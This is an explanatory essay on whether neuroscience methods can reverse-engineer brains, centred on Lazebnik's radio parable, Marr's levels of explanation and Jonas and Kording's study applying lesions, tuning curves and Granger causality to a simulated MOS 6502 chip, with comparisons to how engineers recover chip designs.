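# The limits of reverse-engineering complex systems, and whether current tools can explain brains

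## What it means to reverse-engineer a system and understand it

Reverse-engineering means finding out how a finished system works by examining it. An engineer may do this with a rival's gearbox, without drawings or help from its designers. Neuroscientists have been doing it with brains for over a century by mapping the wiring, recording the activity, and damaging or stimulating parts to see what changes. Mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field, studies artificial neural networks (the trained programs behind chatbots and image recognition) in the same way and tries to explain them by their internal parts and computations.

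Both fields have plenty of results, but people disagree about whether these add up to understanding, partly because they mean different things by the word.

### Neurons and artificial networks

A neuron is a cell that receives electrical signals from other neurons and can respond with a spike, a voltage pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. At rest, the inside of the cell is slightly negative compared with the outside, and incoming signals push that voltage up or down. When the voltage passes a threshold, channels in the cell's membrane open and sodium ions rush in, driving it sharply up. Potassium ions then flow out more slowly and bring it back down. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described this process in equations with only four variables. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, a 2026 essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, cites their model as one that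 both predicted the shape of the spike and explained it.

A given neuron's spikes look much alike, so they differ mainly in when and how often they occur. Spikes affect other neurons through synapses, junctions of varying strength that make the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Experience changes the strength of synapses, and most neuroscientists think this is a large part of how brains learn. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons.

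An artificial neural network keeps the outline of this and drops most of the biology. Its units hold numbers, each computed from other numbers. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and puts the total through a simple fixed function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here b is a constant belonging to the unit, and a common choice of f leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result y becomes an input to later units. A training program sets the weights, usually starting from random ones. It runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, calculates which way a small change to each weight would reduce that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this, often millions of times.

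Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, while what it learns is stored in millions of weights. A researcher can read every weight and compute any intermediate value. Even so, they write, nobody they know feels able to say how such a network decides that a picture shows a cat and not a dog. Interpretability research has grown a great deal since 2019, but full access to a network's parts still doesn't by itself explain how the network works.

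### Observation and intervention

Researchers can gather evidence about either kind of system in two ways. In observational analysis, they record the system's activity without changing it and look for structure in the recordings. In interventional analysis, they deliberately change a part and see what happens. The simplest intervention is ablation, or removing or silencing a part, which is also called a lesion when done in brains.

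Horace Barlow's 1953 study of the frog's eye is a good example of what observation can do. Barlow recorded from single ganglion cells, which carry signals out of the retina, and found that one type fired most vigorously when he moved something like a small black disc rapidly to and fro in front of the eye. An intact frog will often turn, jump and snap at such a disc, and Barlow suggested that the cells were "bug detectors". In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr cites the study among the results that made many researchers, including him, expect that recording from single neurons would explain perception.

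Recordings show that some of a frog's cells fire when something bug-like is nearby, but to learn whether the frog relies on those cells to catch it, researchers have to silence them and see whether the frog still snaps. Ramaswamy (2019) makes the same distinction in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*. Images of neural activity reveal which neurons' activity correlates with a stimulus or a behaviour, but finding the causes requires experiments that disturb the neurons.

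If changing a component Z changes something downstream, Y, then Z has a causal effect on Y. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), a paper on artificial networks, uses this rule to interpret interventions, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Such an intervention shows that Z affects Y, but not what Z does to bring the effect about. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes this gap as the difference between causal relevance and causal role.

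### Marr's three levels

Marr and Tomaso Poggio argued that an explanation of an information-processing machine should answer three separate questions. Marr's example was a supermarket cash register.

At the computational level the question is what the machine does and why. A cash register adds. It adds, and doesn't multiply, because of what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which the goods reach the cashier shouldn't alter the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each pile separately. Buying something and returning it for a refund should leave the customer where they started. In mathematical terms these are the rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses, and Marr says that together they define addition. (Strictly, some stranger operations obey all four as well, so the definition needs a little more than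 Marr lists. The style of argument survives.)

An explanation at the algorithmic level describes how the machine represents numbers and what steps it takes to get from the prices to the total. Most cash registers use decimal digits, add the rightmost digits first, and carry when a sum exceeds 9. They could also use binary. The choice matters because a representation makes some facts easier to see than others. In decimal, for example, it is easier to recognize a power of ten than a power of two, and in binary the reverse is true.

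The implementation level concerns the physical parts. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure that a cash register carries out with wires and transistors. Marr also mentions a machine made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays tic-tac-toe by the standard unbeatable method.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, so a complete account of one could leave the others unexplained. Finding a cell that fires only when a person sees their grandmother would show that such a cell exists, but not what it is for or how a brain could build one from the outputs of simpler cells. *The Philosophy and the Approach* also briefly raises an early form of the worry about method, that someone who recorded from single elements inside an ordinary computer probably couldn't tell what any given element was doing.

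It is debatable how loosely the levels are coupled. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) treats them as interdependent and stresses that practical hardware limits restrict which algorithms are possible, so biological details can provide clues about the algorithm. Marr partly allowed for this. He expected brains and conventional computers to favour different algorithms because a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, whereas a conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates.

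The neuroscientist Ehud Ahissar makes a more basic complaint in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025). Ahissar says that brains evolved by surviving and nobody ever gave them tasks, so it is misleading to treat them as machines for solving known problems. That seems a fair warning against assuming that every circuit has a neat purpose. But we can ask what a frog's eye is good for without supposing that anyone gave the frog a task.

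### Lazebnik's radio

Twenty years after Marr's passing remark about probing a computer, Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, developed a similar thought into a story, *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), which later critics of method in neuroscience have built on. Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, in a field that was publishing about 10,000 papers a year. More than 23,000 publications on a single protein, p53, seemed only to have made its function more mysterious. A colleague had warned Lazebnik that fields reach a stage where more facts bring less understanding. To find out why, Lazebnik followed a schoolteacher's advice and tried biologists' usual approach on a problem with a known solution, a broken transistor radio. The radio had about a hundred components, roughly as many as there are molecules in a fairly complex signalling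 pathway in a cell.

The biologists in the story know only that the radio is a box that should play music. They raise money, buy a large supply of identical working radios, and learn to open them. They sort the parts into families by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot metal particles at the radios and see which ones malfunction. A lucky researcher finds a wire whose loss stops the music completely. The wire matters because it is the only link to a long extendable object, which the researcher names the Most Important Component, or Mic. A student elsewhere then finds a graphite object, the Really Important Component (Ric), and demonstrates that the radio can play without Mic. The camps fight until someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two the radio needs. (Anyone who knows old radios can guess what happened: Mic is the telescopic aerial, Ric belongs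 to the internal one, and the switch changes the waveband. Nobody's experiment was wrong.)

Once the biologists have catalogued every part, every connection and the effect of each removal, Lazebnik asks whether the catalogue helps them repair the broken radio. Sometimes it does. If a cylinder that is red in working radios has turned black and smells of burnt paint, replacing it with a red one will likely fix the radio. But the radio also has tunable components, and if several are out of tune, neither their appearance nor their connections will reveal it. The biologists can't repair that fault, though an engineer or a trained repairman almost certainly could.

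Lazebnik attributes the difference to language. Biologists draw a favourite protein in the middle of the page and connect it to everything else with arrows. Engineers follow fixed rules for drawing circuit diagrams and include the important quantities, so any engineer can recognise an amplifier in an unfamiliar device. Lazebnik dismisses the objection that cells are too complex for this, because a method that does badly on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complicated one.

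Lazebnik's radio comparison is a thought experiment, and no real team of biologists failed at the task. The comparison also favors the engineer, because other engineers built the radio from standard modules, using the same language as the circuit diagram. A cell or a brain may not divide into such modules. Formal language is also of little use without the facts to fill it in. Lazebnik admits in a figure caption that the real radio stayed broken, in part because its circuit diagram was lost.

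### Tests of understanding

Lazebnik's test of understanding was whether someone could repair the system. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied his radio story to a computer chip in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* and added a test of replacement. Under this test, someone understands a brain region when they can describe its inputs, outputs and the transformation between them so accurately that a synthetic part could replace it. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, find this too lenient. Cochlear and retinal implants aim to do the job of damaged tissue, but a device can do the same job without working the way the tissue did.

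Their own test of understanding is whether a person can control the circuit's behaviour. Someone who claims to have reverse-engineered a circuit should be able to name a minimal set of changes that would make it behave in a different, desired way. Requiring a minimal set rules out replacing the whole circuit. They also limit the person's memory, so that nobody can pass by storing a simulation of everything and trying every option.

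Other tests concern what a person can say about the system. For Arjun Bharioke, another of the twelve neuroscientists, understanding a group of neurons would mean being able to correctly predict what they will do, and making a replica would not be enough. However, The Transmitter's *Trading places* notes that an algorithm can predict well from observational data by exploiting spurious correlations, and then fail under certain interventions.

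Ramaswamy's criterion for understanding a system is the ability to answer questions about it quickly. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that asking for the principle, or for what would happen if something were different, is a faster and better way than a track record to check whether competence will carry over to new cases. A track record covers few cases, mostly routine ones, and a student can score full marks on an exam by rote. Gurushankar and Grover also make a stricter demand, treating reverse-engineering as a faithful and short summary of how the system works.

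Another test of understanding a system is whether one can build it. Ahissar quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's line, "what I cannot create, I do not understand", and one of the neuroscientists interviewed by Cashin-Garbutt (2022) in *What does it mean to understand the brain?* calls building a brain the litmus test. Artificial networks weaken this test, because people now routinely create networks they cannot explain.

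It is possible to pass one of these tests and fail another, as the study of planetary motion shows. Johannes Kepler condensed two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations into three laws that predicted planetary positions to within a small fraction of a degree, but he could not explain why planets moved that way. Isaac Newton's laws explained it, and they also covered moons and comets. The Transmitter essay on AI and understanding describes a modern attempt, in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated tens of millions of orbits from Newton's laws and trained a transformer (the type of network behind today's chatbots) on them. The network predicted future positions very accurately. When they trained it further to output the gravitational forces behind the motion, the forces made no sense, and the implied law of gravity changed with the subset of data they looked at. Someone relying on this network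 would easily pass the prediction test but could not state the law of gravity or, the essay adds, send a rocket to the moon.

The philosophers Crook and Kästner argue that there is no fundamental trade-off between how well a model predicts and how much understanding it can give. The orbit experiment doesn't contradict them, since it shows the failure of only one network. It does show that a model's accurate predictions don't prove that it gives understanding.

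How much understanding is enough also depends on the person. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist among the twelve, would accept a coarse and somewhat inaccurate model if it led to good enough predictions or mostly effective therapies. He grants that someone else might reasonably want more.

### Intelligibility

In the terms philosophers of science use, the repairman has an intelligible theory and Lazebnik's biologists lack one. A theory is intelligible to a group of scientists when it has qualities that they value because those qualities make it easier to use. According to *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026), scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and doesn't contradict itself. The last two conditions matter because people can be entirely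 comfortable using a false theory.

By this account's test, scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. Queloz and Beckmann's car mechanic does something similar. A novice driver may know to pull over when a gauge is in the red, but the mechanic knows that fluid circulates between the engine and radiator and that a faulty thermostat can block it. The mechanic can therefore see, without calculating anything, that the engine will heat up and which repair would help.

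Intelligibility in this sense depends on the user as well as the theory. An engineer can find a circuit diagram intelligible when a biologist does not. De Regt and colleagues also concede that the test, which grew out of physics, fits neuroscience awkwardly, because neuroscience has many models but hardly any fundamental theories (they repeat an older description of the field as "theory-poor but model-rich"). They therefore favour a revised version that applies the same criterion to any scientific representation, including models.

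A trained network's list of weights clearly fails the revised test. The list represents the network exactly, but nobody can foresee even roughly what the network will do from the weights without running it. Surya Ganguli and Peiran Gao, whom Gurushankar and Grover quote, wanted to be able to say something about a network's behaviour without simulating it in detail, which the list doesn't allow. The philosopher Chirimuuta, in *Prediction vs. Understanding*, treats this as a question about experts, including the people who built the network, as well as users.

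De Regt and colleagues report that a successful explanation in reverse-engineering separates the components that are part of how a mechanism works from those that only influence it. For example, removing a radio's fuse stops the music, but the fuse has no part in turning radio waves into sound.

### A shortage of data or a shortage of theory

Two claims about what neuroscience lacks run through this argument. The first is that it lacks data. Jonas and Kording say it is popular in their field to believe that large, rich datasets, analysed with advanced algorithms, will lead to fundamental insights into how the brain processes information, though they doubt this themselves. Ramaswamy finds a similar premise behind national programmes in the United States, Japan, China and Korea to develop better tools for recording and manipulating neurons. History supports the belief, since nobody could have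 found Barlow's bug detectors before amplifiers were good enough to record from single cells.

The rival claim is that we lack theory rather than data. Marr thought we lacked an analysis of the problem that a system solves, and Lazebnik thought we lacked a formal language. Lazebnik answers the claim that "we know too little" with an example from biochemistry. Biochemists calculated how fast a reaction should run, measured a different rate, and realized that something was missing, which led them to discover a new enzyme. Without the calculation, they would not have known that the measurement was interesting. A field may therefore need some theory before it can tell which facts it lacks.

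The two claims lead to different predictions about a system in which researchers can already observe and alter everything. If the obstacle is a lack of data, researchers should be able to understand such a system without much trouble. Computer chips and trained neural networks are both such systems, which is why they matter so much to an argument about brains.

Both sides may expect too much. The neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman works towards connectomes, complete maps of the connections between neurons. In Nautilus' *Neuroscience's Existential Crisis*, an interviewer asked him whether a finished connectome would bring full understanding of the brain. Lichtman replied that the word "understanding" would have to evolve, and asked, "Do you understand New York City?"

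## Neuroscience methods tried on a microprocessor

Lazebnik's radio was a thought experiment. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) is also fictional, but it is closer to brain research because its characters are neuroscientists who come across a working computer. One of them puts electrodes on the motherboard and finds stronger high-frequency signals when the disk is busy. Others photograph the heat that the parts give off and decide that the processor is a "hub" because its activity rises and falls with that of so many other parts. A physiologist lowers a fine electrode into the processor and finds a "cell" that prefers certain numbers. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers and shows that the ones with faulty pictures have damaged video cards. Some of this work is useful (the heat images, for instance, let the researchers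 diagnose a broken disk controller), but none of the researchers learns how the computer works.

Three years later, Jonas and Kording published a real version of this experiment, run on a simulated chip. They ran it because, as Jonas explains in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, neuroscientists need the right data to test an analysis, but need an analysis they trust to judge the data. A chip avoids this problem because people designed it and already know how it works.

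### The chip and the games

The chip was the MOS 6502, a processor from 1975. It and a close variant, the 6507, ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and Atari's video game console. The 6502 has 3,510 switching transistors. Each has three terminals, and the voltage at one, the gate, controls whether current can flow between the other two.

A group called the Visual6502 team had already mapped the wiring. They dissolved the packaging in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon in 72 tiles under a light microscope, and traced every transistor and wire, partly with software and partly by hand. Engineers call the resulting list a netlist, and it corresponds to a complete connectome. (The photographs didn't show everything. The team had to infer another 1,018 transistors, which hold wires at a high voltage until something pulls them low, from the layout of the rest of the circuit. So even the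 map owes something to knowing how people build chips.)

With the netlist, the team could simulate the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor accurately enough to run commercial games. The simulation produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording chose three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours". Nobody played them, because the simulator was too slow and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware for the controls. Instead, the chip ran each game from the start for ten seconds, which gave more than 250 frames.

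Electrical engineering students learn a good explanation of how such a chip works. The chip repeats a cycle that begins when it fetches an instruction from memory, such as one to add the contents of two registers (small stores that hold eight binary digits each). A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts on or off. For an addition, the signals switch on the arithmetic logic unit, which adds the numbers, and the result goes into a register or back to memory.

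The explanation continues inside the arithmetic unit. Adding two eight-digit numbers takes a row of one-digit adders. Each receives a digit from each number, a and b, and a carry c from its neighbour on the right, and it produces two outputs:

sum = 1 if an odd number of a, b and c are 1, otherwise 0

carry = 1 if at least two of a, b and c are 1, otherwise 0

To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, the rightmost adder receives two 1s, so it outputs 0 and carries 1. The next adder receives 1, 0 and the carry, and does the same. The third receives only the carry and outputs 1, so the answer is 100, or 4. Each adder consists of a few logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording hoped that the methods of neuroscience would at least point towards this kind of description.

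### What each method turned up

The researchers first analyzed the wiring, using an algorithm they had developed for connectomes. It sorted the transistors around three of the registers into types, according to which terminals connected to which and over what distance. One type contained the transistors that hold a digital state in time with the clock. Two others mostly served as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and another controlled the transfer of data between the registers and a shared set of wires. These groups correspond to functions on the chip, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so a neuroscientist who treated the groups as the equivalent of cell types would have been wrong. The grouping also doesn't reveal the chip's cycle of fetching and decoding instructions.

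For the lesions, they took each transistor in turn, forced its input high so that it stayed switched on, and started each game. A game counted as working if the chip got as far as drawing its first frame. (A transistor stuck on is more like a neuron that can't stop firing than a dead one, so "lesion" is a loose word for this.) The damage made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 transistors stopped two games, and 186 stopped just one. (That makes 3,511, so one of the published counts must be off by one.)

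Some of the 186 transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use, but a neuroscientist might call them "Donkey Kong transistors". Presumably one game uses an operation before its first frame that the other two don't, so the transistors behind that operation seem specific to that game. If a fourth game used the same operation, they would no longer seem specific to one game.

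Jonas and Kording next tried the method Barlow had used to find the bug detectors. They counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel that the chip had most recently sent to the screen. A few transistors showed strong tuning. Some spiked most at one brightness and others had a more complicated curve, much like neurons in visual areas. Jonas and Kording displayed five of these transistors, none of which is directly related to the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arises because stages of the game differ both in brightness and in what the chip is computing.

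The researchers then looked at the joint activity of 64 transistors during the first tenth of a second of *Space Invaders*. Neuroscientists call the pattern of which cells fire together in a short interval a spike word. Most pairs of transistors had little or no correlation, but shuffling the data considerably changed the number firing together, which would not have happened if the transistors were independent. The chip, which is made only of simple switches, therefore combines weak correlations between pairs with strong coordination in the group. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in brains and have often hoped that it would reveal how neurons interact.

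Averaging transistor switching over patches of the chip gave signals like the local field potentials that an electrode records from a patch of brain. The signals had rhythms that differed between regions, and their power fell with frequency roughly as a power law. Some neuroscientists treat such a power law as a strong sign that a system keeps itself near the boundary between order and disorder, and they study regional rhythms for clues about how areas communicate. On the chip, the rhythms are by-products of running a program that repeats operations, and they reveal little about how information flows.

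### Granger causality and the six components

With the same regional signals, Jonas and Kording tried to work out which regions influence which. They used Granger causality, a method named after the economist Clive Granger that is common in brain research. It compares two ways of predicting a signal Y. The first uses only Y's own past:

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + aₖY(t−k) + error

The second adds the past of another signal, X:

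Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + aₖY(t−k) + b₁X(t−1) + … + bₖX(t−k) + error

If the second equation predicts Y reliably better, X "Granger-causes" Y. The conditional version, which they used with k = 20, also includes the other recorded signals in both equations, so a third region driving both X and Y is less likely to create a false link between them. Despite its name, the method measures only whether X helps to predict Y. A barometer reading, for example, helps to predict a storm but doesn't cause it.

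The researchers knew the chip's layout, so they could take each signal from a single functional part, which they couldn't do in a brain. The analysis gave arrows from the decoder to the status bits (which record facts such as whether the last result was zero), from the decoder to the registers, and from the registers to the accumulator, the register where results of arithmetic collect. The arrows to the status bits and the accumulator match real influences. For *Donkey Kong*, the method also drew a link between two parts of the decoder that work independently. For *Pitfall*, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Someone without the circuit diagram couldn't have told the correct arrows from the wrong one.

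The last method used all 3,510 transistors at once. Non-negative matrix factorisation takes a large table of activity X, here with a row for each transistor and a column for each of 100,000 time steps, and approximates it as a product of two much smaller tables:

X ≈ WH

H holds a few time courses, W holds each transistor's share in each of them, and neither table has negative entries. Jonas and Kording chose the number of time courses by hand, settling on six because that gave the most interpretable result. They then compared the six with 25 signals whose purpose on the chip they knew. One time course closely followed the chip's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it.

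All of this is correct, and the 6502 does run on a two-phase clock. But this result, the most favorable in the study, depended on having the 25 known signals for comparison. Without them, a researcher would have had only six unlabeled curves. Neuroscientists usually take such a match as a sign that the variable matters to the brain. The chip does need its clock, but knowing that it has one doesn't explain how it adds.

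### The argument from the chip to the brain

Jonas and Kording's argument from these results has three premises. First, a method that can explain brains should also be able to explain a simpler information-processing system that people already understand. Second, the standard methods didn't explain the chip, which is such a system. Third, the chip is enough like a brain, in the ways that affect these methods, for the failure to apply to brains too. If all three are true, there is little reason to expect the same methods to explain brains, and more data won't change that, since the researchers already had complete data on the chip.

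The 2017 study's conclusion concerns methods of analysis, so it doesn't show that "we are far from duplicating the brain with electronics", as Communications of the ACM presented it. If anything, the chip suggests the opposite, because the Visual6502 team built a working duplicate from the wiring and the known behaviour of a transistor before anyone computed a tuning curve for it. A duplicate brain may well be far off anyway, because nobody knows the input-output behaviour of every neuron in a brain.

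### Whether the methods failed

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that when Jonas presented the work at a 2015 MIT workshop, some of the audience said they had had the same idea years before, and others told him he was attacking a straw man. In *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), a public question session on Reddit, Jonas said that one critic had claimed the paper only proved its authors were bad experimentalists, and that many others agreed with the criticism of every method except the one they used themselves.

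The straw man complaint has some merit. Neuroscientists usually start with a question about a function, combine several kinds of evidence, and use each result to design the next experiment, rather than applying one analysis to one dataset. Jonas and Kording concede much of this and call their tests a check on the "naïve use" of the methods. They also point out that the factorisation could detect only linear relations, and that a chip starting a game shows only a small part of what it can do. They judged the results themselves, comparing each one with what they already knew, and didn't test how much someone unfamiliar with the chip could work out by combining them.

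In the Reddit session, Kording answered that neuroscientists normally use these methods naively. People who develop methods like Granger causality know that the connections they compute are statistical, but he said that every experimentalist he had discussed this with read the connections as causes. That is one person's experience, but if it is even roughly right, the study used the methods in the way that most affects what neuroscientists believe.

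In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) tested several methods, including Granger causality, on the same chip. To find out which transistors affect which, they first forced each distinct transistor to a different value, one at a time, and compared the chip's activity over the next half-tick of the clock with an undisturbed run. They then measured how well each method could identify the causal pairs from the undisturbed recordings alone.

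Causal pairs are rare (about 300 of 36,000 pairs in one stretch of *Donkey Kong*), so the researchers used a score called average precision, which is 1 if a method ranks every causal pair above all the others. Random guessing would score below 0.01 in that stretch. Granger causality averaged 0.13 over the *Donkey Kong* tests, the same as plain correlation, which doesn't try to distinguish cause from effect. A transformer that the researchers had trained on other transistors, with the right answers provided, averaged 0.48. It did about as well on *Pitfall* and *Space Invaders*, although they had trained it only on *Donkey Kong*.

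Granger causality did much better than chance but still gave a mostly wrong picture of what drives what. This test used a simpler version of the method, applied to pairs of transistors rather than regions, so it doesn't show how accurate the 2017 arrows were. The recordings contained more causal information than the standard methods extracted, which is encouraging. But the trained method had to learn from many known causes, and a neuroscientist could get those only by disturbing a great many neurons.

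The true causal effects also changed over time. Disturbing transistor 452 at one moment affected a large part of the chip, because it acts on a wire that leads to the clock. The same disturbance at two earlier moments affected only a few transistors or hardly any. Transistor 134 had wires leading to others but affected none of them at the moment it was tested. A diagram with one fixed set of causal arrows would therefore have been wrong for this chip, even if each arrow had been right at some point.

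### Whether a chip is enough like a brain

Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". A small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications, while evolution shaped brains over millions of years. Unlike a brain, a chip does the same thing every time it is in the same situation. Brains also have spare circuits that can take over when others fail, and their connections change whenever they learn. Sejnowski concluded that nobody should expect methods for understanding brains to work on chips, or the reverse. The 2017 blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* was sarcastic about the premise that a brain works like a supercomputer, which it also ascribed to the large brain projects.

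Jonas and Kording accept nearly all of these differences but reply that most of them should have made the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor, whereas a human brain has hundreds of types of neurons. The chip is also tiny by comparison and free of noise, and an experimenter can reach every part of it. In the Reddit session, Jonas said that the biggest problem for lesion studies in complex animals is probably the brain's ability to recover from damage, which the chip lacks. The reply seems right on these points, since noise and self-repair won't help a method that fails on a system without them.

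Sejnowski's remaining point is harder to answer. A computer's program is separate from the machine, but in a brain, he said, "the software is the hardware". The blog SelfAwarePatterns develops this into an objection to the lesion experiment. *Donkey Kong* is a program and the 6502 is a general-purpose machine, so there was no reason to expect a transistor to be specific to one game. Brains are much slower than chips, and an engineer who needed good performance from slow parts would build functions directly into the wiring. This fits the evidence from patients, in whom damage to a particular region very often removes a particular ability. On the chip, nearly nine-tenths of the lesions either stopped every game or had no effect.

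A commenter on the post gives the example of a computer simulating a neural network that recognises cats. The processor works through the simulated neurons one after another, so damage to one transistor can affect all of them. The biological equivalent would be deleting a gene from every neuron, and nobody would expect that to show which neuron does what.

This objection weakens the lesion result as evidence about brains. According to the post, Jonas replied that we can't be sure brains have no layer of software of their own, which is true but doesn't make one likely. The post proposes testing lesions against the chip's general abilities, such as adding, comparing and storing. That would surely be more informative, but the experimenter would already have to know that these are the chip's basic abilities, which the lesions were supposed to help find out. Removing the whole graphics chip would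 neatly separate one function from the rest, but Jonas and Kording don't think that knowing where a function is amounts to understanding it.

Kording's later work gives another reason to doubt that a method good enough for brains should work on anything simpler. Wang and Kording argue that methods for finding causes should learn the patterns of one domain and be used only there. Their transformer, trained on simulated brain scans, did very well on most of the simulations it was tested on, but less well on the few that behaved very differently from its training examples. If the best methods are specific to one domain, a method that suits brains could fail on a chip for reasons that have nothing to do with brains. Tuning curves may be an example. Barlow controlled what the frog saw and recorded from cells one step from the outside world, whereas the 2017 tuning curves came from transistors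 deep in a processor while it ran a program.

That weakens the argument somewhat, but a specialist method still has to be shown to work on cases with known answers, and for most of the methods in the study, nobody has such cases from real brains. The failures on the chip show that the kinds of results neuroscientists get, including tuned cells and regional rhythms, can appear in a system where they mean very little, though this doesn't show that the methods fail on brains.

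*Testing our tools* (2016), a post on a linguistics blog, argues that if an ordinary digital processor gives brain-like data, such data can't show that brains are not digital computers. This is correct, but the same data can't show that brains are digital computers either. The researchers also introduced some of the resemblance themselves when they converted the processor's on-off switching into spike trains. They admit that this step may be artificial, and add that in brains, too, the spike is only an approximate description of what a cell does to its neighbours.

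### Looking for the adder

Several critics thought that better experiments would have explained the chip. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster proposes working from the bottom up. An experimenter would vary the voltages on one transistor and observe the output, which would soon show that it is a switch. Testing a handful of transistors the same way would reveal the logic gates. The next step would be to take a small circuit, set its inputs and read its outputs. A one-digit adder has three inputs, so eight trials cover every case, and anyone who knows binary arithmetic would recognise the result. Benster thinks the researchers might have reached an account that would satisfy an engineer if they had described all the modules and had the wiring diagram to connect them.

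Jonas and Kording partly agree. They write that someone who understood binary numbers well might be able to find an adder if they could control the inputs and outputs of one small region, as physiologists do with a slice of brain tissue. They also say they would have learned far more from lesions if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was executing. They deliberately didn't do this because neuroscientists can't make an animal perform a single isolated operation. Even a simple task involves attention, several senses and movement at once.

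Testing circuits one by one requires knowing where each circuit begins and ends. The eight trials work only after an experimenter has picked out the right three input wires from among thousands. Benster recognizes this problem and ends by asking what the modules of a brain are and whether it has any that form a hierarchy like the chip's.

*Brains and Car Engines, revisited* (2017) recommends recording instead. If neuroscientists knew all of a brain region's inputs and outputs while an animal behaves normally, the post argues, they could see what the region computes, and a theory of how it does so would follow almost by itself. The post predicts that this approach would give a full description of the chip's arithmetic unit. The simulator recorded every wire, so it had already captured all of that unit's inputs and outputs. Jonas and Kording didn't try this analysis, and it might have worked.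 But the recordings don't show where the unit begins and ends, and they cover only the sums that came up while three games were starting.

The post also describes an experiment on real brains that counts against the hope it expresses. Researchers implanted electrodes on the input and output sides of a part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, while animals did a memory task, and fitted equations that predicted the output from the input. When they blocked that part with a drug, the animals did terribly, but they could do the task again when a chip supplied the predicted output. The device is impressive, but the fitted equations worked only for that task. The post concludes that the researchers had captured a correlation and learned nothing general about how the region produces its output.

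### How engineers recover a chip's design

Engineers sometimes need to work out what a netlist does, to check a chip for a hidden back door or find out whether a rival copied a design. Often they have only the finished hardware to work from. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on this work, 77 of which concern the step from a netlist to an explanation. Engineers call an unexplained netlist a "sea of gates", and they start by dividing it into smaller parts.

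To identify a chip's modules, reverse engineers rely on expectations about how designers work. Parts of one module usually have more connections to each other than to other parts, and are often close together. The eight bits of a register go through the same processing, so the circuits around them look alike and receive the same control signals. Control circuits stand out because their next state depends on their current one, which creates loops in the wiring.

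Next, engineers compare the pieces with a library of known circuits. In an adder, a carry travels from the lowest digit upwards, so the lowest input digits can affect many output digits and the highest only a few. This pattern helps engineers recognize an adder and work out the order of its wires. Once an engineer suspects that a piece is an adder, a program can check whether it gives the same output as a true adder for every possible input. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023) used this approach on an unfamiliar circuit called Maggie. The researchers searched for chains of connected carry gates and tested whether each candidate chain computed A + B, A − B, or, as a counter would, A plus or minus a constant.

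Jonas and Kording had written that if they had known the processor contained adders, they could have searched for them. The search through Maggie shows how useful that kind of knowledge is. The engineers needed the wiring and a good idea of what people put on chips, but no tuning curves or lesions.

Even so, no program goes all the way from gates to an explanation. Karadağ and colleagues found that almost all the published algorithms assume a netlist without errors, which is unrealistic for a map made from photographs. Many work only on tidy designs, but in real ones the control circuits and the arithmetic often merge into one large loop. Human experts still have to do the last step, working out what the recovered procedure is for, and hardly anyone has studied how they do it. *RTLREX* (2026), which uses a language model to guide the recovery of a readable description, notes that earlier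 tools left gaps on a standard set of contest circuits.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) still treats the 6502 as the clearest demonstration that a map of a structure doesn't explain its function, and calls the missing ingredient "a structural theory of function". The engineers' work supports that reading but also limits it, because a complete map was enough for people who had a theory of what they were looking at. In their summary for general readers, Jonas and Kording claim only that many approaches fall short "when used naïvely". They never suggest that a processor is beyond understanding. But the engineers' theory consists largely of a catalogue of parts that other engineers invented. Neuroscientists have no such catalogue for the brain, and they don't know whether it evolved from a comparable set of standard parts.

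## What recordings and interventions can each establish

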